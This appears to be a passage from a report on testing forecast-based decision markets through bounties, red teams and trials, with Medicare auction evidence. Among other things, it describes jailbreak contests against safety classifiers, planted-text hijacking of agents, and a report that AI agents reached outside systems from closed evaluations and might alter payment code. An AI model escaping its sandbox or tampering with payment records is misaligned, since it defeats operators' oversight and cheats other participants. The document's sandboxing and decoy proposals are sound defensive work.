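Some AI companies define a bug by the harm it does. OpenAI's safety bug bounty accepts reports of serious misuse even if no security flaw is involved (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*). Attacks that use planted text to hijack someone's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

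Designers of a forecast-based mechanism can use its tolerances for deviation gain and decision loss in the same way. For the supplier market, a valid report would describe a strategy that earns over $50 more than honest trading, or one that makes a smaller extra profit but lowers the chance of on-time delivery by more than 0.02. The finder would submit a list of trades, and the judge would run them in a test copy of the market to measure their average profit and effect on the decision.

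### What the bounty has to beat

Someone who finds an exploit can report it or use it. Let B be the bounty, p the chance she sees of the operator actually paying it, G her expected profit from using the exploit, and F the penalties she expects if she does. If she cares only about money, she reports when

p·B > G − F, or B > (G − F)/p

The agent in the supplier market, for example, earns $500 if B wins and can gain $135 per purchase by reporting both suppliers near 0.45. Suppose she expects the exploit to work for 20 purchases, so G is $2,700. She also sees a 10% chance of a $5,000 penalty, so F is $500. If she is 80% sure that the operator will pay, the bounty has to exceed $2,200/0.8, or $2,750.

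Capping the stakes sharply lowers the bounty needed. If the buyer uses the market only for smaller contracts that earn the agent $400, the lie still costs her $265 but brings in only $320. Her gain falls to $55 per purchase and the bounty falls to $750, so cutting the stakes by a fifth cuts the bounty by almost three quarters. On contracts that earn her less than about $331, the lie loses money.

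This works only if she expects the cap to last. If she thinks the buyer will soon lift it, she may keep quiet and wait for the larger profit. With a bounty of just over $750, waiting is better for her unless she thinks there is at least a 73% chance that someone else will report the exploit first. A bounty offered during a low-stakes trial should therefore be as large as full stakes would require.

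An outsider with no interest in supplier B can't use this exploit, but she can sell it to someone who can. Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues noted in *Enter the Hydra* (2018) that gray markets may pay ten to a hundred times the official bounty for a critical software flaw. The operator should therefore base G on the participant who would profit most from the exploit.

The bounty may still be worth paying. If a late delivery costs the buyer $5,000, the agent's lie causes an expected loss of $2,000 per purchase, or $40,000 over 20 purchases. Theft is harder to deter this way because the thief gains whatever the owner loses, so without penalties, a bounty large enough to exceed the thief's profit costs the owner at least as much as the theft.

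### Hydra's smaller bounties

Polymarket pays 10% of the money directly at risk, subject to a minimum and a maximum, for reports of the worst smart-contract flaws. Someone who finds such a flaw and could take all the money will report it only if her scruples and the penalties she expects outweigh the other 90%.

Breidenbach and colleagues designed Hydra so that much smaller bounties would be enough. Hydra runs several independently written versions of the same smart contract side by side. If their outputs differ, it stops, pays a bounty to whoever caused the difference, and starts a procedure for returning the funds. A thief can succeed only with a flaw that affects every version in the same way.

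Suppose a hacker finds a flaw in one version. She can claim the bounty now, or keep looking for a flaw in all of them and risk someone else claiming it first. Let α be the honest hunters' combined speed divided by hers, and let the exploit gap be how many times more common it is for an input to break at least one version than to break the whole system. Her chance of finding a full exploit first is 1/(α·gap + 1), so claiming the bounty is better if

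bounty > balance/(α·gap + 1)

Data from an old NASA experiment with three versions of a program gave an average gap of 4,400. If the contract holds $1m and the hacker works as fast as all the honest hunters combined, a bounty of $228 is enough. With a gap of 75, closer to the lowest figure from the same experiment, the bounty would have to be about $13,200. The operator therefore needs a good estimate of how often independent programmers make the same mistake.

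The formula also fails if the hacker can see other people's claims before they are processed. On a blockchain, she can watch for a rival's claim and pay to have her own processed first. She then never loses the bounty by waiting, so the bounty again has to exceed the whole balance. Breidenbach and colleagues address this by disguising claims as ordinary transactions and requiring a deposit. They put a Hydra token contract on the Ethereum blockchain with a $3,000 bounty. In an ordinary bounty programme, a platform employee who reads incoming reports has a similar advantage, so few people should have access to the reports.

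Hydra wouldn't catch a hidden incentive, because three correct versions of the supplier market with a deterministic rule would all pay the last trader $335 for the same lie. But testers can still follow Hydra in paying for partial discoveries, such as a lie that changes the decision but doesn't yet make a profit, while the finder still fears that someone else will get there first.

### Writing the programme's rules

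| Choice | Existing practice | For the supplier market |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Polymarket excludes attacks that need a stolen administrator key | Any move open to a participant, including bribes and false delivery records |
| Duplicates | Kalshi pays only the first reporter; Polymarket pays once per underlying flaw | One full reward per hidden incentive |
| Disclosure | Kalshi requires silence until it has resolved the problem; Polymarket requires written permission to publish | Silence until the repair or a fixed deadline |
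| Earlier use | Kalshi disqualifies anyone who tries to exploit the flaw before reporting it | The same, with free use of the test copy |

Paying once per incentive stops a finder from splitting one exploit into several reports to get paid for each. But it gives nobody a reason to report that a repair has failed. An extra reward for defeating a repair would help, as long as it is small enough that finders don't gain by holding back a second version of the exploit.

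The operator should require strong proof of an exploit, but finders should be able to produce it without doing harm. Polymarket requires a working attack on a local copy of the blockchain for serious smart-contract flaws and forbids unauthorised tests on the live system. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without a reward because they wanted proof that would have required a real attack. Some market exploits pose a similar problem, because a test copy with no traders can't show how many token holders would sell into a proposer's buy wall. The operator should therefore supply simulated traders and accept the attack if it works against a plausible range of them.

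Finders also need to know that the operator won't sue them. Polymarket's published terms contain many prohibitions but no such promise. An operator can't promise that regulators or other traders won't take legal action, which is another reason to keep testing off the live market.

Polymarket and Kalshi both reserve the right to decide who gets paid. This makes a bounty less credible, so it has to be larger. If the agent in the example were only 40% sure of being paid, the bounty would have to rise from $2,750 to $5,500. Results from the test copy can settle most questions about profit and decision loss, and an independent judge can settle the rest.

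A large bounty also tempts insiders to plant an exploit and have a friend report it. Polymarket requires identity checks and bars current and former staff and anyone who worked on the affected code, but neither measure stops an insider from tipping off a friend. The operator should record who drafted each rule and check for connections before paying. It should also have someone other than the drafter attack each new rule before the bounty covers it. If that review catches half of all planted exploits, planting one for a $2,750 bounty is unprofitable on average for any insider who would lose more than $2,750 by being caught.

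### What a larger reward buys

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025), written mainly by Google researchers, provides the best recent evidence on how reward size affects bug reports. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports of highly severe flaws rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month. Reports to two Google programmes that kept their old rewards did not change significantly.

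The number of new participants per month stayed about the same, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive, and existing participants found more of the most valuable flaws. The higher reward seems to have attracted skill and effort more than additional people. Wang and colleagues caution that something else could have changed at the same time. Their data end in 2024, before AI tools transformed the work.

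### Machine-written reports

Language models have made it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Oyama and colleagues list the consequences. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, reported a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Other programmes introduced deposits, required working demonstrations or limited how much newcomers could submit.

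Polymarket asks for a $5 deposit with each report. Cantina doesn't keep the deposit after every rejection, but even if it did, a $1,000 reward would make it worthwhile to submit any report with more than a 0.5% chance of success, ignoring the time spent writing it. A deposit large enough to stop a flood of reports might also deter honest finders.

Oyama and colleagues model that risk. In their model, the rules raise the cost of participating for honest hunters but not for attackers, who never use the platform. In one example, raising that cost by about a third cuts the number of expert hunters from 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more of the flaws first, but if processing is expensive enough, the company saves money overall. Each remaining hunter wins more often, so the platform's statistics may improve while the company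 becomes less safe. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out worthless reports, so it doesn't capture the main benefit of such rules.

If a mechanism comes with a test copy, the operator can filter reports better by requiring each one to include trades that the copy can run, and automatically rejecting any report whose trades don't produce the claimed result. Reports that involve a new move, such as sending an empty box, will still need a human reader.

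It is less clear how well AI agents perform as bounty hunters. Oyama and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which agents exploited software flaws that others had already disclosed, which is easier than finding new ones. Wang and colleagues treat AI's contribution to finding valuable flaws as an open question. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that unverified reports will become cheaper, while validated reports that help with the repair will earn a premium. It also recommends that studies of AI bug-finding state how many reports people had to review. This number matters because an agent that finds five exploits is far less useful if people have to review ten thousand reports to identify them instead of ten.

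### Red teams and their instructions

An operator can instead hire a red team and pay for its time. The operator then knows who searched and for how long, but its instructions influence what the team finds.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI systems, 38 of them carried out by people. The instructions ranged from a request to make the AI behave badly to detailed lists of harms. Feffer and colleagues then had a language model rewrite instructions from five human exercises to name different harms more or less precisely. An AI attacker followed the resulting 45 sets of instructions in 22,500 attacks on five language models.

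| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model to attack. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker, because those features came from only five original texts that also differed in other ways. No people took part in the attacks, so the effect on human red teams could be larger or smaller.

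Still, a team told to look for profitable false forecasts will probably spend little time on delivery records. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that no one was asked to look for. The operator can give one team a broad brief, such as making as much money as possible, and ask others to concentrate on proposal wording or settlement. Examples may help a team succeed, but the study counted successful attacks rather than different kinds of attack, so teams given an example could also end up mostly copying it. Readers will need to see the briefs to know what the results cover.

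### What an unclaimed bounty shows

If nobody claims a bounty, there may be no exploit, or too few skilled people may have looked for one. Someone may also have found an exploit and decided they could earn more by using it than by reporting it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests to defeat filters that stop a language model from answering dangerous questions. In the first, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would work on all ten test questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one. Anthropic then opened an updated system to the public for a week, with eight questions, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal method.

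The contests aren't directly comparable, since the systems differed and automatic grading gave the public participants faster feedback. But a failed search can prove little. If the true rate in both contests were one success per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find nothing 44% of the time. Finding nothing in 3,000 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one success per 1,000 hours.

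Hours of testing matter only if the testers are capable and free to try different approaches. Some AI companies restrict who can enter. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal method to $50,000 but requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Anthropic kept another contest invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Restricting entry makes participants easier to count and support, but it may exclude people with unusual ideas.

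The operator can plant exploits to check whether capable people are looking, just as it can to test a search program, if it pays for them like real ones. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes adding artificial bugs to make bounties more effective. If participants find nine of ten varied planted exploits and nothing else, the unclaimed bounty is fairly good evidence against other exploits of the same kinds and difficulty. If they find none of the planted ones, it is almost no evidence that other exploits are absent. The operator should also keep duplicate reports, even though it doesn't pay for them, because the overlap between independent finders can help it estimate how many exploits remain.

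## Laboratory and limited live trials

Laboratory and limited live trials let real people take part in a setting where their mistakes and attacks do little harm. These trials can show how real opponents respond to an attack and whether a manager would act on a price she distrusts, which simulations and test copies can't. But every way of limiting the harm also changes the participants' incentives, so an exploit that doesn't appear in a trial can still appear at full scale.

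### What each kind of trial keeps and removes

| Trial | Incentives it preserves | Incentives it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Paid laboratory subjects | Cash for good trades and, if the experimenter adds it, for steering the decision | Careers, reputations, side deals, time to prepare |
| Play money | Prizes and status; outside benefits, if the forecasts steer a real decision | Fear of losing money; the cost of tying it up |
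| Real money, but forecasts don't steer the decision | Pay for accuracy; profit from changing the outcome or its record | Any reward for steering the decision through the price |
| Small real stakes | Most incentives, in miniature | Attacks that take a lot of work or money to prepare |
| Capped influence | Pay for accuracy and some reward for steering | Attacks that pay only if the market usually decides |

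Operators can also limit harm by choosing a low-stakes question. In Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste*, traders bet real money on one person's film ratings. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested a decision market with social scientists for choosing which published experiments to repeat. A bad choice there mostly wastes research money.

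Hidden incentives can remain even when the forecasts are kept out of the decision. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes markets that ran alongside a funding round and paid out according to the final allocation. In such a market, anyone with a say in the allocation could place a bet and then vote to make it win.

Small stakes can hide an exploit if the operator reduces the attacker's potential gain but not the cost of the attack. As in the bounty example, the lie by supplier B's agent is unprofitable on small contracts if b stays at $1,000, so a trial on those terms would miss it. If the buyer tries a contract worth $50 to the agent instead of $500 and also cuts b to $100, the lie costs $26.50 and brings in $40. A trial could then reveal the exploit, though an agent may not bother to lie for a $13.50 profit.

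Capping the market's influence raises the same difficulty. Suppose the buyer follows the market in a randomly chosen tenth of decisions and ignores the forecasts in the rest. If she pays for the forecasts as usual in every case, the lie costs the full $265 and raises B's chance of winning by only 0.08, which is worth $40. The lie becomes profitable once the market controls about two-thirds of the decisions. If she instead voids the trades whenever she decides for herself, the lie's expected cost falls to $26.50 while its benefit stays at $40, so it again gains $13.50. Voiding the trades makes the trial a better test for attacks, but it also cuts honest traders' expected rewards to a tenth.

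### Managers who stop trusting the price

The simulations described so far mostly assume that the decision follows automatically from the forecasts. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan had people make the decision. They ran 14 laboratory sessions of 14 rounds each, for a total of 196 markets. Each session had eight traders and four managers.

In each round, one of three states was true. Half the traders learned that one of the two false states was false, and the other half learned that the second was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. They had two minutes to trade three contracts, one for each state, and only the contract for the true state paid out. The managers saw the transaction prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it did not,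 and earned 100 if the vote kept the status quo.

In eight of the 14 rounds, two traders were manipulators. They would receive 1,000 units if the managers adopted the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false. In half the sessions, each round began with an announcement of whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the other participants knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

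| Manipulators | Announced? | Highest price was on the true state | Votes that followed the highest price | Right policy adopted | Average value to a manager of the policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 93% | 89% | 93% | 355 |
| None | No | 95% | 76% | 76% | 281 |
| Two | Yes | 75% | 59% | 59% | 143 |
| Two | No | 68% | 58% | 43% | 113 |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices were as informative as in the first row, but the managers followed them less often, and the share of votes for the right policy fell from 87.5% to 71.4%. With seven sessions on each side, the evidence for this drop is only suggestive (p = 0.065). The evidence for the rise in votes for the status quo, from 2.4% to 13.1%, is slightly stronger (p = 0.045).

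A manager should follow the highest price if it is right at least 62.5% of the time. It met that threshold on average even with manipulators present, but managers often voted against it. Choo and colleagues calculate that if each manager's own vote had decided the policy, the managers would have averaged less than the 100 units they could have earned by ignoring the market. Majority voting corrected some of their mistakes, which is why the last column stays above 100.

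The manipulators averaged 605 units per round when the managers knew about them and 667 when they didn't. They would have earned 250 by doing nothing if the managers had then chosen the right policy. The reported votes and payoffs imply that they lost only about 16 to 28 units through false trading. They also profited when the managers distrusted the price, because they lost 400 units under the right policy but gained 100 under the status quo. An attacker who benefits from inaction may only need to make the price look unreliable. In the unannounced sessions, votes to keep the status quo account for over a third of what the manipulators gained from the decisions.

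Managers could have done better by looking at how far apart the prices were. In markets with manipulators, the highest price pointed to the correct outcome in 25 of the 28 cases where it was at least four times the next highest. An operator could publish such figures from earlier rounds so that managers know when to trust a price. Choo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which markets outperformed group discussion when some members had reason to mislead, although participants trusted the groups more.

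The 75% and 68% figures depend on a design that pools information unusually well. Deck, Lin and Porter had earlier found that manipulators made prices in a simpler laboratory market completely uninformative. The contracts in the experiment that produced the two figures also paid out whichever policy the managers chose, so nobody could lie about an option without risking a loss, as they could if the market for a rejected option were voided. An experiment on the two-option exploit would need contracts whose payouts depend on the decision.

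### Random trades in 817 markets

Hanson and others expect traders to correct a manipulated price quickly because they can profit by doing so. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a platform where users traded a play currency convertible into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each of 817 markets to have its price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5 points, or left alone. They excluded markets where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than about $2.

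| Time since the trade | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Busy markets recovered faster. Half the gap closed within a week in markets with above-median trading in the previous 24 hours, compared with a fifth in the other markets. Questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, seemed to recover faster too, probably because traders could check the price against an outside estimate. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 each, only 37% of the gap closed within a week.

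Rasooly and Rozzi had expected much more correction, and their simulations help explain why it was so weak. Cautious traders limit their bets, so 11 simulated traders with fixed beliefs reversed only about 40% of a push. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own belief, they reversed none of it. In the whale simulation described earlier, by contrast, traders received new evidence in every round.

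Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank but remained visible on all six days for which they had complete data. Among markets with recent trading, the gap closed by 43%, compared with 51% in the original experiment, so real money made no obvious difference, though the second sample is too small to rule out a moderate one.

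An attacker in a decision market could raise the forecast for one option and lower the forecast for its rival. If the effects lasted as they did on Manifold, a single pair of trades a week before the close could overturn a lead of up to 7.5 points. However, nobody was using the Manifold prices to make decisions. In a decision market, other traders would have more reason to trade against the attacker or to join in. Rasooly and Rozzi also chose their trades at random and never repeated them, and they think a determined manipulator could do better.

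Operators could use the same method in their own trials by making small random trades and measuring how long the effects last. They should warn participants, because secret false trades would be deceptive, but the warning could create the kind of suspicion that Choo and colleagues observed.

### Optimism's grant contest

Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, used a play-money futarchy to award real grants in 2025. The aim was to increase the total value locked (the assets that users have deposited) on the Superchain, a group of linked blockchains. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and the organisation's Grants Council each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP, the network's token. The market paid forecasters according to each project's growth over 84 days.

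The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots from the sign-ups, which left 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades. Nearly nine in ten of the forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance.

| Project | Market's forecast of growth | Council's rank | Grant from the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59m | 2 | Yes |
| SuperForm | $48m | 3 | Yes |
| Balancer & Beets | $47m | 6 | Yes |
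| Avantis | $44m | Below 10 | Yes |
| Polynomial | $41.2m | Below 10 | Yes |
| Silo | $41.2m | 8 | No |

The forecasts for the five winners total about $239m. A commenter on the findings put their actual growth at about $31m, so the market overestimated it by roughly $200m.

Even so, the market's five choices grew by $32.5m more than the council's top five. Most of this advantage came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place, so slightly different council scores would have removed most of it. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but it also picked the worst performer on either list. Rocket Pool, which the market ranked first and the council second, ended with nothing on the agreed measure, apparently because people were confused about which deposits counted.

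### Why the forecasts were too high

Play money could have inflated the forecasts by leaving a starting point that was too high uncorrected. Every project's market opened at $50m, and the ten highest forecasts closed between $37m and $59m. A sceptic with real money at stake would have had good reason to push the forecasts down. On Optimism's governance forum, one forecaster complained of "false abundance", because each project came with its own supply of play tokens, so betting on one project didn't reduce the tokens available to bet on the others.

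The prizes made matters worse. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) sets out how the organisers divided 10,000 OP among the top 30 forecasters. They ranked them by

score = 0.25 × profit in play tokens + 0.75 × percentage profit

The forecaster in 30th place had a return of about 60%. Someone who expected to make 20% by trading on her honest opinion would win no prize, just as if she had lost everything, so she had a reason to gamble on a long shot. A contest for the top places can remove the incentive to be honest, even if each trade rewards honesty in play tokens. But gambling could push forecasts in either direction, so the prizes are a better explanation for large errors than for high forecasts.

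The grants are a more direct explanation for high forecasts. A project's team gained 100,000 OP if its forecast reached the top five, and buying cost its members only play money. Participants on the forum pointed out that teams could easily coordinate. The final forecasts for Polynomial and Silo were equal to the nearest $0.1m, but only Polynomial won a grant. A forecaster who started with only 100 play tokens hesitated to sell because the sale would have changed the top five.

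Choosing the five highest of 22 noisy forecasts would also tend to select overestimates. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Optimism found that the market overestimated growth across all the projects.

The trial can't separate the effect of play money from the effect of the grants, because every market had both. To separate them, the organisers would have to assign projects at random to four groups:

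| | Forecasts can win a grant | Forecasts have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Play money | What Optimism ran | Shows the effect of play money alone |
| Real money | Shows the effect of the grants alone | Baseline |

The organisers should vary the opening forecast at random within each group to measure how much it matters. With 22 projects, each group would have only five or six, so they would need several rounds.

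The trial also exposed an error in the payment code. The script that ranked the forecasters read the winner's 790% profit as 7.9, which produced a score of about 105 points instead of 692. Optimism had to correct the results after announcing them. Calculating one score by hand before the announcement would have caught the mistake.

### Was the council a fair comparison?

A participant in the council's vote objected that its members had received little more than a list of names, with no details of how each project would use a grant. The council normally studies detailed plans and negotiates over them. This voter had left some slots blank and thought the council made "a poor control group". Choosing projects at random would have been a better comparison.

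The organisers replied that they had advised the council to follow its usual process, and that any departure from it was the council's own decision. They also said that the council's access to richer information was part of what they wanted to compare. This may settle who was responsible, but if the voter's account is right, the comparison is still flawed because the market competed against a council that wasn't doing its normal job.

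The random comparison is easy to add afterwards. A program could calculate the total growth of each of the 26,334 possible sets of five projects out of 22 and rank the market's choice among them. The result would slightly favour whoever chose projects that received grants, since a grant may itself cause growth. Repeating the calculation in other currencies, as the voter suggested, would also help, because the dollar value of deposits can rise without any new deposits.

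### A trial with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on a cryptocurrency exchange, followed with a real-money trial in July 2025. Four lending projects competed for one $100,000 grant (Geer, 2025). Over five days, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000. The grant went to Morpho, whose deposits then averaged $207m over 30 days, 11.8% more than expected.

This looks far more accurate than Optimism's trial, but real money may not be the reason. The two trials also differed in the number of projects, the waiting time and the question asked. Forecasting the total deposits of a project that already has many is easier than forecasting growth.

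The Foundation also published two versions of the rule for choosing the winner. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) announced that the grant would go to the project with the highest forecast. In the later account, it goes to the project with the largest difference between its forecasts with and without funding. These rules can pick different winners. Suppose traders expect one project to reach $200m with the grant and $190m without it, and another to reach $50m with it and $30m without it. The first rule funds the larger project, while the second funds the project that the grant would help more. Traders need to know which rule applies because it determines which misleading trades are profitable.

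The launch plan had a second round with two grants of $400,000 each. Raising the stakes in steps is sensible if the operator recalculates the gain from each known exploit before every step. Total prizes eight times as large as in the first round could attract people who ignored that round. Geer already lists stronger protection against insider bias among the improvements needed.

### The coin market on Manifold

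Most live trials mix many incentives, but a small market can isolate one. The blogger Dynomight had predicted that a market choosing between the two coins in the first section, with chances of heads of 0.60 for coin A and 0.59 for coin B, would overprice coin B because of the selection problem. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up that market and planned to reveal the truth about coin B a day before it closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price soon rose to about 0.90. Another user opened side markets to correct the overpricing, but it persisted.

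A price of 0.90 is roughly what the theory predicts if traders allow for some mistakes. Let α be the chance that the market picks the wrong coin even after the truth about B is known. A fair price for B is then

0.59(1 − α)/(0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α)

which equals 0.90 when α is about 14%. With no mistakes it would be 1.

The truth did come out before the close, and the final prices reflected it, so the selection problem distorted the price without harming the decision. A market with an unpredictable close would be more dangerous. Suppose the market is equally likely to close before or after the truth about B comes out. B's fair price is then about 0.74, so B would trade above a coin with a 0.70 chance of heads. If the market closed early, the operator would toss B, and the chance of heads would be 0.11 lower than with the other coin.

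In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that prices in both versions are biased. He proposes opening a new market just before each moment when the operator might decide, with waiting as a third option beside the two coins. A follow-up trial could test whether this works, since it relies on traders correctly valuing the option to wait.

Manifold users also tested a decision market by having it play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles committed to a move in advance, and market prices then determined the opposing move. Tumbles could trade to mislead the other traders, except in the last 12 hours of a round. The market won a best-of-seven match 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time. The ban on late trading also let the other traders trade after Tumbles, which removed the timing that the two-option exploit depends on.

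### Isolating AI participants

Stake caps don't limit harm from AI agents in a trial the way they limit harm from people. A person who can win only $50 has little reason to put much effort into winning it, but an AI agent instructed to maximise its earnings may try just as hard for $5 as for $5,000. The harm it can do depends on which systems it can reach.

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from evaluations that were supposed to be closed. A forecast-based mechanism gives agents a reason to try the same, because an agent that can change the payment code or the record of outcomes can earn more without forecasting well. In a trial of the supplier market, the operator should keep the payment code and delivery records on machines that the agents can't reach, and accept only trades in a fixed format from them. Agents that need news can have a fixed set of documents instead of internet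 access. Before the trial starts, a red team should try to break out of the system. During the trial, the operator can leave a decoy, such as a file labeled as future delivery results, and stop the trial if an agent opens it.

Agents isolated from outside systems can't bribe a carrier or look up a competitor's plans, so the trial can't test whether they would. Simulated services, such as the fake carrier website suggested earlier, can let agents try some of these actions safely. If people and AI agents trade together, the operator also has to restrict messages between them, because an agent could ask a human trader to run a program or pass on a file.

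## What pre-deployment tests have caught and missed in auctions and markets

Trials of forecast-based mechanisms are too few and too recent to show how often testing works. Auctions and stock markets have a longer record, and in a handful of cases we can compare what testers found with what happened later.

### Medicare's median-price auction

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays for wheelchairs, oxygen equipment and other devices for home use. In 2003, Congress told the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), to set prices for this equipment by auction. CMS accepted the lowest bids until it had enough suppliers to meet demand, and it paid every winner the median of the winning bids. Winners could refuse to supply at that price.

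Together, these rules reward insincere bids. Suppose a supplier's cost is $800. If she makes the lowest bid allowed, she will almost certainly be among the winners. She can then sell if the price is above $800 and withdraw if it isn't, so she loses nothing by bidding falsely, as with the false forecast for A in the two-option example. But if enough suppliers do the same, the price falls so low that hardly anyone will supply.

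Merlob, Plott and Zhang, in *The CMS Auction*, tested the rules on students in October and November 2010. Each auction had 12 or 16 suppliers, each with one unit to sell and a randomly drawn cost between 100 and 1,000. The buyer wanted seven units, and the lowest bid allowed was 50. For comparison, the students also bid in an "excluded-bid" auction, in which the seven lowest bidders have to sell at the eighth-lowest bid. A supplier does best in that auction by bidding her true cost, because her bid determines whether she sells but not how much she gets.

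| Price rule | Can winners withdraw? | Suppliers | Units bought, out of 7 | Price, as a share of the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded bid | No | 12 | 7 | 104% |
| Excluded bid | Yes | 12 | 5.8 | 84% |
| Median | No | 12 | 7 | 89% |
| Median (Medicare's rules), first run | Yes | 12 | 4.2 | 70% |
| Median (Medicare's rules), second run | Yes | 12 | 2.2 | 35% |
| Median (Medicare's rules) | Yes | 16 | 1.7 | 33% |
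| Median, with an entry fee of 50 | Yes | 16 | 3.8 | 67% |

Under Medicare's rules without the fee, the buyer got all seven units in only 3 of 138 rounds and got none in about a fifth of them. The median of seven bids is the fourth lowest, so four bids of 50 are enough to set a price below every supplier's cost. About one bid in five was at the minimum, and the students bid the minimum more often as they gained experience.

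Small repairs didn't solve the problem. Making the bids binding secured all seven units but forced some suppliers to sell at a loss, and real suppliers, unlike those in the laboratory, could stay away. The entry fee eliminated the minimum bids, which suggests suppliers had made them out of calculation rather than spite. A tester who counted only minimum bids would have approved this repair, but suppliers with high costs stayed out, and the buyer still got only about half of what it wanted.

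### From the laboratory to the field

The experiment took place after suppliers in the first nine areas had bid, but before the new prices took effect in January 2011. CMS could still have acted on the warning, but it kept both rules and extended the programme to 91 more areas in July 2013.

In *Can Competitive Bidding Work in Health Care?*, Ji (2021) estimates that the programme cut prices by 45% and the quantity supplied by 11%. Ji obtained the suppliers' bids through a freedom of information request and inferred their costs by assuming that they bid to maximise profit. On average, the auction price was 6% below the price at which supply would have met demand.

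The effect in the laboratory was therefore in the right direction but much too large. With private costs and no entry fee, the students supplied only 25% to 60% of the units the buyer wanted. Merlob and colleagues note that CMS could adjust the quantities suppliers offered before it calculated the price, which gave its officials some control over the result and may explain the difference.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the fall in quantity was a shortage. Ding, Duggan and Starc (2021), in *Getting the Price Right?*, found a fall of only 4.3%, concentrated among patients for whom the equipment was less clinically appropriate. But Ji found similar declines among first-time and repeat users of the same equipment, and delays for patients leaving hospital. If the programme had mainly cut unnecessary use, first-time users should have been less affected.

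Ji used the inferred costs to simulate two standard auctions, one paying all winners the lowest losing bid and the other paying each winner its own bid. Either would have lowered prices by about 43% without a shortage, so CMS could have kept nearly all the savings. This test uses real suppliers' bids instead of students' bids, but it assumes that the suppliers bid optimally under rules that many of them may have found confusing.

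CMS replaced the median with the highest winning bid a decade after the experiment. CMS's *Bid Results for Round 2021 of the DMEPOS Competitive Bidding Program* attributes the change to feedback from stakeholders and doesn't mention the experiment. Contracts took effect only for back and knee braces, which earlier rounds hadn't included, so nobody can compare the two price rules on the same products.

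For the next round, due to start by January 2028, CMS will pay the 75th percentile of the winning bids, according to its *Durable Medical Equipment, Prosthetics, Orthotics, and Supplies Competitive Bidding Program* (2025). About a quarter of the winners will again be offered less than they bid. CMS also screens for unrealistically low bids and requires a $50,000 bond for each area. It has since proposed doubling the bond for nationwide competitions to deter insincere bids. The 2010 experiment didn't include a bond or a percentile price, so a new experiment with both would be worth running before the contracts begin.

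### A tournament rule that couldn't be tuned

In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, research teams enter programs that buy components and sell finished products. The programs bought heavily on the first day, even after the organisers changed several rules to discourage it. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, then used empirical game-theoretic analysis to estimate how much the programs would buy early at different storage costs. They concluded that no reasonable storage cost was likely to have stopped the early buying.

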